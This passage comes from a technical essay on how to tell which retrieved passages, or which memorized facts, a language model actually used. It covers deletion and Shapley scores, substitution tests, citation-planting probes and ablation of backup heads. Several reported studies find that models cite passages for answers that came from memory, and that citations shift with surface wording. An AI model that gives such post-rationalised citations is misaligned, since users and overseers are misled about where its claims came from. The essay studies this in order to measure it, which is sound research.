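In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) compared these scores on 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with ten documents, five of which could contribute to the answer. For each group size from two to five, they tried every possible group of documents and found the one whose removal made the original answer least likely. They then counted how many documents in that group were also among the highest scoring.

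| Score | Model runs per question | Share of the most damaging group found |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.52–0.62 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.65–0.73 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Shapley | 1,024 | 0.70–0.80 |

The ranges cover three models and all four group sizes. Choosing documents at random would find 20% of a group of two and 50% of a group of five. For groups of five, leave-one-out found 59–61%, only slightly better than chance, while Shapley found 74–78%. ContextCite did about as well as Shapley with a tenth of the model runs, so its linear model was good enough for most of these prompts. But the comparison measures only how well the scores predict the effect of deletions, so it doesn't show whether a model used the documents with the highest scores.

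To study redundancy directly, Nematov and colleagues invented facts that no model could have memorized. In one example, two documents described the traditional greeting in Blimpton, touching elbows and saying "Flurp be with you", and eight others did not help with the question. Whichever copy came first got the higher score, and swapping the copies reversed the scores. However, the scores measure the probability of the answer's exact wording, which also followed the first copy, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model relied more on that copy.

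They also concluded that the scores cannot distinguish duplicates from documents that each supply a different part of the answer. In both cases, one document scored high and the other slightly lower. The calculation for two passages shows why more model runs do not resolve this ambiguity.

Nematov and colleagues also tested questions that require two steps. One document named Lyra Vael as the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon, and another gave Vael's salary. The model needed both documents to answer a question about the salary of the planet's most popular actor, but every method gave much more credit to the salary document. Nematov and colleagues consider this a failure to credit the first step. Another explanation is that the salary document contains both the actor's name and the figure, so it makes most of the words in the answer likely even without the other document. Under either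 explanation, a document can get a low score even though the reasoning required it.

Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their six-page prompts, using the text-only model and 128 random deletions. They compared 24 correct answers whose evidence had a copy with 44 whose evidence seemed to occur only once. The highest-ranked block of gold evidence ranked 13th on average when there was a copy, and between second and third when there was none. With a copy, that block also received only about a third of the usual score. All the instances of the fact together received about as much as a single block without copies, so ContextCite had divided the credit among them.

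The average ranks are rough. The 95% interval for the evidence with copies runs from 3rd to 29th, and the scores from 64 and 128 deletions correlated at only 0.46. But the overall pattern matches the calculation, in which two copies get half the credit each and three get a quarter each. A system that cited only its few highest-scoring blocks could leave out every source of a well-supported fact.

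### What a share of credit means

The bridge example now has five sets of scores, all calculated from the same 32 possible prompts.

| Scoring rule | A or B | C or D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep-only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 5/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Random half-deletions | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The rules disagree because they weight the prompts differently, not because they make different assumptions about what the model did. A Shapley value of 5/12 means that A completes the answer in five-twelfths of the orders in which the passages can be added. This doesn't measure how much of the date the model took from A, which may have been all of it or none.

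Like the degree of responsibility, a Shapley value falls when another copy is added to the prompt, whether or not the model uses that copy. A third copy of the date lowers A's value from 5/12 to 3/10.

This would matter to a company that paid publishers according to their Shapley values. Suppose a city register and a newspaper each supply one passage containing the date, and the model can't get the date any other way. Each publisher would receive half the payment. If the newspaper got a second copy of its article into the prompt, its share would rise to two-thirds, even if the model took the date from the register every time.

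## Testing reliance when the model already knows the answer

The payments to the two publishers depended on the model having no other way to get the date. If the model remembers the date from training, it answers 1931 with or without the passages. There is no credit to divide, so both publishers receive nothing, even if the model took the date from the register.

### A path that deletion cannot reach

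Suppose the model in the bridge example has memorized the date, but uses its memory only when the passages don't give it. It now answers 1931 to all 32 prompts that a tester can make from the five passages.

| Test | Model with no memory of the date | Model that remembers the date |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, B and C | Does not know | 1931 |
| Keep only A | 1931 | 1931 |
| Keep only E | Does not know | 1931 |
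| Search for minimal sufficient sets | {A}, {B} and {C, D} | The empty set |
| Search for minimal flipping sets | {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} | None |

This model uses its memory only as a backup, so it got its answer to the full prompt from the documents. Yet deletion makes every passage look unused, and the keep-only test makes every passage look sufficient, even the irrelevant E. The pruning search deletes all five passages without changing the answer. There is no flipping set either, because a flipping set must include a passage from every sufficient set, and here the empty set is sufficient but contains no passages.

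### Asking the question with no passages

A tester can check whether a model is able to answer a question from memory by asking it without any passages. Models can often do this on popular benchmarks. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on three sets of questions that require combining facts. The models correctly answered 31–50% of the HotpotQA questions, 39–63% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA and 75–82% of those from QASC.

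The wording of the prompt can change the result of a no-context test. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a no-context run with the system's usual instruction not to use internal knowledge. The model gave no confident correct answers on any benchmark. When pushed to guess, it could reach most of the full system's accuracy on one of them. A tester who reuses the normal prompt may therefore mistake compliance with the instruction for a lack of knowledge.

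A model that answers correctly with no passages may still fail when given passages that don't support the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests six models without tools and then with a search tool whose document collection no longer held the supporting evidence. The share of questions that a model got right in at least one of four attempts fell from 26.1% to 6.2% on average, and from 44.5% to 8.0% for MiniMax M2.5. The remaining documents, some of them chosen to be misleading, apparently led the models away from answers they could give without tools. A model may therefore still have a fact in memory even if its answer disappears after a deletion.

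### Why knowing an answer does not mean recalling it

If the model answers 1931 without any context, its answer to the full prompt could have come from memory or from passage A. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can produce the same text either way.

Researchers compared the internal activations of nine models with and without a passage in the prompt. From the differences, they could tell fairly well whether the passage was probably in a model's training data, while the output alone was almost no help. But they warn that this does not show whether the model relied on the prompt or on its training. A model can use a passage in its prompt even if it was trained on that passage, and a new passage can lead it to recall something similar from training.

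### Attribution scores before and after a model learns the facts

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller controlled what three open models knew by training a copy of each on a collection of cybersecurity texts. On multiple-choice questions asked without passages, accuracy rose from 42.2% for the original LLaMA3-8B to 76.6% for its trained copy, and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

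For each of 1,987 questions, they assembled six passages, three from the training texts and three from texts outside the training collection. Four attribution methods ranked the passages. To judge the rankings, they measured the original model's accuracy with no passages, with all six, with only the top-ranked ones, and with all except those:

utility = (accuracy with top passages only − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

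removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Suppose accuracy is 40% with no passages, 80% with all of them, 70% with only the top one and 60% with all but the top one. Utility is then 30/40, or 0.75, and removal impact is 20/40, or 0.5. The no-context baseline matters because the model gets 40% right without any passages, so the top passage adds only 30 of the 70 points.

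These measures work only if the passages raise the model's score. If the model already scored 79% without them, both formulas would divide by a gain of one percentage point, and a few lucky guesses could change the result greatly. The original models therefore suit this calculation better than the copies that had learned the facts.

The table gives the utility and removal impact of the top three passages for the largest model, Qwen3-32B. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking on the original model matched its ranking on the trained copy, across all three models. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and the top ranks count most.

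| Method | Utility | Removal impact | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.39–0.56 |
| AttriBoT (leave-one-out) | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.34–0.47 |
| TokenShapley (uses internal representations) | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.42–0.46 |
| TracLLM (combines leave-one-out and keep-only scores) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.34–0.37 |

TracLLM's top three passages helped the model as much as all six, but removing them erased less than half of the gain. The other three passages made up for much of the loss, so these prompts contained redundant evidence even without counting what the model already knew.

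The rankings changed a great deal once the models had learned the facts. By the same formula, two random orderings of six passages would have an average agreement of about 0.32, so the lowest scores in the table are barely better than chance. It is less clear how much of this change comes from the new knowledge, because the comparison does not include a copy trained on unrelated texts, and methods that use random deletions, such as ContextCite, can produce different rankings from one run to the next.

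Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each passage as either supporting the answer from the prompt or covered by the model's memory. One adaptation is the leave-one-out rule that would wrongly attribute the bridge's date to the model's memory. The best method labelled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, they counted a passage as covered by memory if it came from the training texts. A model can still use such a passage when it appears in the prompt, so some labels they marked as wrong may have been right about what the model used.

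### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

Since a tester can't delete what a model has memorized, another approach is to make the documents contradict it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced this method for question answering in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, they changed a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany".

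Among answers that matched either the original or the substitute, the share matching the original rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. These figures are for questions the models had seen in training.

Abbas and colleagues turned this into a test of whether an answer came from the documents:

1. Ask the question with five retrieved passages and record the answer.
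2. Find a year or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the case if the number also appears in the question.
3. Replace the number everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
4. Ask the question again.
5. If the model reports the false number, attribute the claim to the passages. If it repeats the original, attribute the claim to memory. If it reports neither, discard the case.

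For example, they changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. When they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model gave the true year, 1977, and cited three of the passages.

They ran the test on 800 questions answerable from Wikipedia, usually moving dates by 18 to 40 years.

| Model | Claims the test could decide | Attributed to memory | Memory claims with a citation | Other claims with a citation |
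|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The share attributed to memory generally rises with size among the Qwen models, though the differences among the three largest are uncertain. Size is not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B has a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice as large.

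The models attached citations to claims they recalled from memory about as often as to other claims. None of the cited passages could support the recalled claims, because the test had removed the original number from every passage. Even so, an automated citation checker did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

### Numbers left in the titles

An early version of the test replaced numbers in the text of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029. If the model took 2016 from the title, the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

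Abbas and colleagues found this flaw by having people judge 97 answers without seeing the test's results. The people disagreed with the test on 18 answers, 15 of them because of the titles. Editing the titles and excluding questions that contained the original number lowered the rate from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

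A title that states the fact counts as a copy of it, and overlooking a copy makes a substitution test misleading, just as it does a deletion test. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported that models tend to keep the original answer when only some of the passages change.

### How far to move the number

The rates also depend on how false the new number is. Abbas and colleagues tried three distances with two models.

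| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, attributed to memory | Qwen2.5-14B, attributed to memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The original prompts and answers were the same however far the dates were moved. If 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory before the edit, moving the dates further could not have raised that share to 16.3%. The increase must have come from how the model reacted to the new dates. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures how implausible the new date is, and they call the result "resistance to contradicting evidence". They consider the smallest change the closest to a test of where the answer came from.

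Qwen2.5-14B, the largest Qwen model tested, often flagged the edited numbers. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, or 25.7% of its records, it gave both the false number and the memorized one and objected to the source. Qwen2.5-7B did so once. Even when the edits shifted dates by only two to five years, the 14B model objected in 7.9% of its records.

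Abbas and colleagues attribute these answers to the passages because the answers report the false number. Excluding these answers would raise the 14B model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither choice is clearly right, since the model used the passage for its answer and its memory to question that answer. More capable models may object more often, but Abbas and colleagues did not test any model above 14 billion parameters.

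### Why deletion scores separate the two sources weakly

A substitution test requires a new answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues checked whether scores that take less computation could predict its results. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random claim from memory as more likely to come from memory than a random claim from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

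Leave-one-out scored only 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. One reason for these low scores is that deleting a passage removes a source of support without forcing the model to choose between two values. If the model has also memorized the number, deletion barely lowers the number's probability, whichever source the model used.

The best scores, which averaged about 0.79, compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact point where the answer stated the number. But such scores mostly reflect whether the model already knew the number, not whether it used that knowledge. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the difference.

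| With no passages, the model | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the original number | 191 | 29 |
| Did not give it | 199 | 6 |

The model's answers followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 claims it already knew. Treating every known answer as coming from memory would therefore contradict the substitution test on 87% of these claims. The no-context run can also miss an answer the model has memorized. For the six claims in the bottom right corner, the model failed to produce the number without passages but repeated it when the passages said something else. Some of these six may be labeling errors, since the software matches strings of digits and once took "1982" from "1982–83".

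### What following the edit shows about the original answer

The substitution test creates a disagreement between the passage and what the model learned in training, which was not in the original prompt. Suppose passage A is the only passage, the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931, and the tester changes the date in A to 1932.

| Source of the original answer | When passage and memory disagree, the model follows | Answer after the edit | Test attributes the original answer to |
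|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | The passage | 1932 | The passage (right) |
| Passage | Its memory | 1931 | Memory (wrong) |
| Memory | The passage | 1932 | The passage (wrong) |
| Memory | Its memory | 1931 | Memory (right) |

The answer after the edit depends only on whether the model follows the passage or its memory when the two disagree. The tester has to assume that the model uses the same source when they agree to infer where the original answer came from. But a model could read a date from the passage and reject it if it conflicts with memory, or recall a date and drop it if the passage contradicts it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility as a limitation, noting that a model may use a passage and still keep its answer when the passage is changed.

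In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) argue more generally that tests based on conflicts confuse the source of an answer with the way a model resolves a conflict. To avoid this, they trained a small classifier on the internal activations of models that had only one source available. Either the model knew a name that the passage omitted, or the passage gave a name the model didn't know.

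They then applied the classifier to questions that the model could answer from either source, and it attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. This is close to the result of the substitution test, where 191 of 220 known claims (86.8%) followed the edit, although the two studies used different questions. The agreement is some evidence that models usually rely on a passage when they have one, even if they know the answer.

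However, the classifier's score fell to 0.724 when Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage. It therefore responds partly to the answer appearing anywhere in the prompt, which could inflate its figure. The researchers also had no independent record of which source the models used when both were available.

Edits can change an answer for other reasons too. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with another name for the same person, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Nothing in the passage contradicted the model's memory, but at least 15% of the time its answer matched neither name. In a sample of those answers, 40% were variants of the original that strict matching had rejected, while others were unrelated words from the passage or made up. A tester can use a harmless edit like this as a control to measure how often rewriting alone changes the answer.

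The quality of the new text also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. Models kept the memorized answer 47% of the time in the one that used simple name swaps, and followed the passage 96% of the time in the one that used fluent false passages. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that models rely more on memory when a passage is less plausible. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that models treated real retrieved documents differently from artificial ones, and warns that generated passages distort such studies.

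A substitution test is better suited to questions about future behavior. Someone who maintains a company wiki may want to know whether correcting a page will correct the model's answer. That depends on whether the model follows the page or its prior knowledge when the two disagree. A substitution test measures this directly, provided that the edit is as plausible as a real correction.

The test has narrow coverage, though. About 70% of answers to the main set of questions contained a suitable number, but only 16.5% and 21.8% of answers to two other sets did. The test also discarded 19–24% of records because the answer gave neither number, and those cases may differ from the rest. Three people checked 120 verdicts for the 14B model, and their majority view matched 82.8% of those with a label. Most disagreements were over answers that reported the false number while objecting to it.

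### Removing the memory without creating a conflict

A tester can avoid the conflict by changing the question along with the documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues replace the names in the question, the passages and the expected answer together, so the facts stay consistent but describe people and places unfamiliar to the model. They reject a new question if a model answers it correctly without the passages in any of three attempts. The three models they tested answered 1–17% of the remaining questions correctly without passages.

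In the bridge example, the tester could rename the bridge and the mayor throughout the prompt and shift all the dates by the same number of years. The model could then no longer answer from memory, so it would lose the answer once every path to it in the documents was deleted, and deletion tests would work again. But the result may not hold for the original prompt, where the model may recall the famous bridge's date instead of reading it from the documents.

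A tester can instead use real documents about recent events. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built, and every model tested answered fewer than 2% of them without searching. Such questions are useful only for a limited time, because later models may learn the answers in training.

Another option is to ask questions that the documents cannot answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls these "knowledge-gap canaries". If a system answers one, even correctly, the answer did not come from its documents. The rate at which systems answered these questions varied about sixfold. This test shows whether a system uses its memory when the documents lack the answer, but not which source it uses when they contain it.

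Researchers can also train a model to have little memory of facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text. Without passages, a 3-billion-parameter model of this kind correctly answered 3.8% of one set of factual questions, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary version. Deletion tests should be much easier to interpret on such a model, but results from it cannot show where the ordinary version got its answers.

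## Finding out which passage the model actually used

Suppose the bridge prompt contains only A and B, and the model, which has not memorized the date, answers 1931. Deleting passages can't show whether it used A, B or both, because a model that reads both copies and one that stops at the first give the same answer to every shortened prompt. Testers can look for other evidence in how the answer is worded, how the model responds when they change only one copy, how its citations move, and what happens inside the network.

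### Wording that matches one copy

Two passages that state the same fact often use different words, and the answer may repeat the words of one of them. This happened when Nematov and colleagues studied duplicates using an invented greeting. One passage described people "touching elbows while saying" a set phrase, and the other required "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". Mistral-7B's answer included "touching elbows while saying" when the passage with those words came first in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the passages, the answer included the other quoted phrase.

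Both answers describe the same greeting, so a test that only checks whether the answer survives would miss the difference. Lewis's later theory covers such cases because it includes effects on how something happens as well as whether it happens.

The tester should count a word as evidence only if it occurs in one copy and nowhere else in the prompt. Both of Mistral's answers began "The traditional greeting in Blimpton", which is how one of the passages begins, but the question contains the same words, so Mistral may have copied them from there.

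When the model's wording matches one passage, swapping the order of the passages helps to explain why. In the greeting example, the wording followed whichever copy came first, so the model was not simply choosing the phrase it preferred. Suppose instead that a city register says the bridge "opened to traffic" in 1931, a newspaper says it "was inaugurated" then, and the model writes "was inaugurated" in both orders. The model may be relying on the newspaper, or it may prefer that phrase. If the tester exchanges the phrases, so that the newspaper now says "opened to traffic", and the model's answer changes to match, the model is following the newspaper.

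Even a clear match in wording shows only where the words came from, since a model could rely on both copies for the fact and take its phrasing from the first. An answer of just "1931" has no distinctive wording to match, and a paraphrase may have very little. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that found two parallel copying routes in language models. One copies exact pieces of words, and the other copies whole words as concepts, for tasks such as translation and paraphrasing. An answer produced by the second route could depend entirely on a passage without sharing its wording. Nematov and colleagues wrote only 20 sets of passages for each kind of relationship and judged the results by eye, so it isn't known how often wording identifies a source.

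### Changing the date in one copy

Changing the date in every copy makes the documents conflict with what the model learned in training, while changing it only in A makes A conflict with B. The table shows how three hypothetical models would respond if A came first in the prompt.

| How the model works | Used for the original answer | A changed to 1932 | B changed to 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first date | A | 1932 | 1931 |
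| Reads both, and follows the first if they differ | A and B | 1932 | 1931 |
| Reads both, and reports both if they differ | A and B | 1931 and 1932 | 1931 and 1932 |

The first two models respond identically to these edits and to every deletion. A citation to B in the original answer would be faithful for the second model but not for the first. The edits show that the model follows A when the passages conflict, but not that it ignored B when they agreed. If the two models give the same answer to every possible prompt, no other change to the prompt can tell them apart.

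The third model's response is more informative. It could not have detected the conflict without processing the date in B, and it had no information beforehand about whether the dates would match, so it must have processed B's date in the original prompt too. But a model can process a date without relying on it, just as the soldiers heard the sergeant but obeyed the major.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the edit itself may have led the model to switch to another source.

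Researchers with access to the network can make a similar edit without changing the text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a prompt that mentions a name twice and replaces only the internal value at the first mention, which is the information that an attention head (a unit that carries information between words) can collect there. If the head copies from the first mention, its output should follow the substituted name, but if it responds only to the repetition, its output should stay the same. This replacement is the paper's direct evidence of copying. The text contains no contradiction for the model to comment on, but the internal values for the two mentions now differ, so later parts of the network may still respond to a conflict.

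### Planting words in an uncited passage

The planting probe, which moved the Heath Ledger citation to a cartoon's plot summary, tests the citation instead of the answer. In one case from Wallat and colleagues' original version of the probe, Command R+ answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two documents. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the same two documents plus the Nixon passage.

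The model cited the planted document in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These figures exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan added a control when they repeated the probe with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in September 2026. Each prompt contains five passages. The software takes the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence in the answer, plants them in a passage that the sentence did not cite, and checks whether the matching sentence in the new answer cites that passage. It then repeats the run without the planted words and subtracts the rate at which the model cites the passage anyway.

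They also tried the probe with passages from other questions and with passages already cited for another sentence.

| Passage that received the words | Natural Questions, planted | Natural Questions, control | RAGTruth, planted | RAGTruth, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0% | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Brought in from another question | 10.8% | 0% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Already cited for another sentence | 84% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

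The control rate for the first row must be essentially zero. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, the model's output has no randomness, and the software chose the passage because the original sentence did not cite it. The planted words therefore account for the entire 14.0%.

The last row shows why a control is needed. It gives rates of 84% and 90% for a citation anywhere in the answer, but the model had already cited every one of these passages before the researchers planted anything. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words, the rate on Natural Questions was 13.0%, compared with 0% without planting.

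They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations moved in 12.8% to 14.7% of cases, about as often as the original model's.

### What a moved citation shows

The control supports the claim that four planted words can change which passage the model cites, but it doesn't show that the first citation was wrong. Khan and Bhuyan go further than this evidence when they conclude that roughly one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful.

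A model that took Heath Ledger's name from the Ledger article may still switch its citation to another passage when matching words are planted there. Another model might recall the name from training and then look for the passage that best supports it. That model will keep citing the Ledger article after the words are planted, even though its citation was post-rationalised. Whether a citation moves is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it was faithful.

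The planted passage also now contains part of the claim, and the model is instructed to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may cite the altered passage because it is following this instruction, but they did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happens. Wallat and colleagues tested a similar explanation by giving the model only the planted document. The model produced the original phrase again in 14–21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had the documents it first cited. Most planted documents were therefore not enough by themselves, but some may have supplied or suggested the answer.

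The passage that receives the planted words may already state the same fact as the passage the model first cited. If the model used both passages but can give only one citation per sentence, the planted words could make it cite the second instead of the first, and both citations would be faithful. This could have happened on Natural Questions, where all five passages came from the same document for 186 of 499 questions. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the rate was 14.8% on HAGRID, another Wikipedia-based set, which had no such questions.

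The probe is still good evidence that citations respond to surface wording. A tester could improve it by planting words from the claim that don't include the answer, such as "in Batman: The Dark Knight". If the citation still moved, it couldn't be because the passage now contained the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also suggest varying where the words go, since they always put them at the end of the passage.

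### How a model decides to cite

The planting results fit what van Dort and Heuss found inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where matching names strongly influenced whether the model cited a document. In their main example, a document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for Uganda's capital. An early layer adds information to the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and this information then passes to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in the run with a relevant document and the run with an irrelevant one, but swapping the activation at that one word between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation.

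Many components contribute to whether the model cites. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10–30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

Turning these components up and down gives the strongest evidence that citing is partly separate from answering. Multiplying one group's output by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on accuracy. Multiplying another group's output by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. If someone can add or remove a citation while the answer stays the same, the citation alone is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

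The two processes may still share some components. Van Dort and Heuss did not map the components that produce the answer, so they could not measure the overlap. Their detailed analysis also used one document at a time, so it shows how the model decides whether to cite, but not how it chooses between two passages that both state the fact.

### Attention to a passage

Attention seems to offer a more direct answer, since each head assigns weights to the earlier words it draws information from. *OmniTrace* (2026) uses these weights to attribute sentences to sources. It averages them across all heads in the last third of the layers, then adds up the weight on each source. For the bridge prompt, this would show how much attention A and B each received as the model wrote "1931".

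But an attention head can attend to a passage without taking the date from it. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) distinguishes selecting a source from transferring its content, and the surrounding words can affect which source is selected even if they don't supply the answer. B might therefore help direct the model to the date in A, and the answer would then depend on B even though the date came from A.

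*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) avoids part of the problem by measuring how much an attention head adds to the answer's score instead of where it attends. The method finds heads that transform the information they collect, which attention-weight methods miss.

OmniTrace also has a trained version, which gives some heads more weight than others. It learns these weights by predicting what happens when parts of the input are hidden. That may improve its scores when each fact appears once, but when there are copies, it has the same weakness as deletion. If hiding just A or just B changes nothing, the training does not reward crediting either.

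### Components with backups

Mueller's warning about redundant causes applies to ablation, in which researchers switch off one component of a network and measure the change in the output. Suppose either of two neurons can keep a third close to its maximum activity. Switching off either one alone has little effect, so the researcher may wrongly dismiss both.

He cited two 2023 findings as examples of preemption. In GPT-2 small, researchers had found "backup heads" that contribute more when other heads are switched off. Another group had found that later layers of a larger model partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one, which they called the Hydra effect.

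Mueller was right that simple ablation finds a backup component only after the researcher has removed the one the model normally uses. Mueller also claimed that simple ablation would find the main component, but this holds only if the backup compensates incompletely. If a backup head makes up the whole loss, as Billy's rock would have done for Suzy's, switching off the main head leaves the output unchanged, and ablation misses both heads.

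In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how close the GPT-2 case comes to this. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. Three main heads help it to choose "Mary". Its preference, measured as the difference between the scores for the two names, averaged 2.57 across the prompts. Switching off the three heads reduced this only to 2.29, a drop of 11%, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablation detects the main heads here but greatly understates their importance, and a researcher who ignored effects below 15% would discard them.

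They also proved that a completely inactive backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in every measurement of it taken while the main heads are working. They therefore switch off each candidate twice, first with the main heads working and then with them removed, and look for candidates whose effect is larger the second time. This ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was not merely responding to a damaged network.

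Backups also occur in larger models and in heads that matter for grounded answers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt. When ten of them were switched off in GPT-2 XL, the network recovered 0.97 points of the lost score difference, 0.51 of which came from increased contributions by other components. But backups are not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components that four models used to distinguish animate from inanimate things, searched for a substitute, and found almost nothing.

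### Idle backups or standing opposition

It's also unclear whether these heads are backups in the philosophers' sense. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the heads oppose another component all the time, and that removing that component releases the opposition, rather than that the heads switch on when it fails.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal from one or two important neurons and then reversed it. A component that acts only after a failure should not respond until the signal falls below some level, while one that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to it. Across four models, 68 of 81 components responded in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On the name task, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test also responded in proportion, all by opposing the signal.

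The evidence comes mainly from one task, judging statements true or false, so it may not apply to longer answers. It is consistent with one of Gong and colleagues' figures, since the eight backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the main ones, whereas Billy's rock contributed nothing to the shattering.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where several sets of components are active at once and each would be enough to produce the answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) comes closer to finding it. It reports that models often contain more than one set of components that can produce the same answer alone, and that some of these sets share no components. However, the model may not have actually used every set that could produce the answer.

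The same caution applies to Mueller's advice to add a component's signal to runs that lack it as well as remove it from runs that have it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that removal alone cannot fully recover components when any one of them is enough, and that combining the two methods finds more of them. But adding a signal, like keeping only one passage, shows what can produce the answer, including backups that played no part.

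### Freezing one path and removing the other

Halpern's method of removing Suzy's throw while holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit suggests a better test that researchers can run on a network. Gong and colleagues switched off the three main heads while freezing the eight backups at their original outputs, so the backups couldn't compensate. The score difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. This made the total drop about 0.85, three times the drop from simple ablation.

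A tester could apply the same method to A and B by removing the information the model takes from A while freezing what it originally took from B, then doing the reverse.

| Used for the original answer | Remove A, freeze B | Remove B, freeze A |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Answer disappears | No change |
| B only | No change | Answer disappears |
| Both, each enough | No change | No change |

These results separate all three cases, which no deletion test can do, but in practice they would be less clear. If the model divides its attention between the copies, the frozen contribution of one may be too weak to produce the answer alone, so the answer might disappear in both tests. It would also disappear in both if the model gave the answer only when the two sources agreed.

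Separating the two contributions is even harder. In most language models, the internal values at B's position can include information from earlier text, so if A comes first, they may already contain A's date. Freezing what the model takes from B could therefore preserve a date that came from A. The words of the question can also carry information from the document, as "Uganda" did in van Dort and Heuss's question, so the tester would have to block the flow of information from A to both B and the question. All of this requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give for their commercial systems.

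## Running the full test and reporting the result

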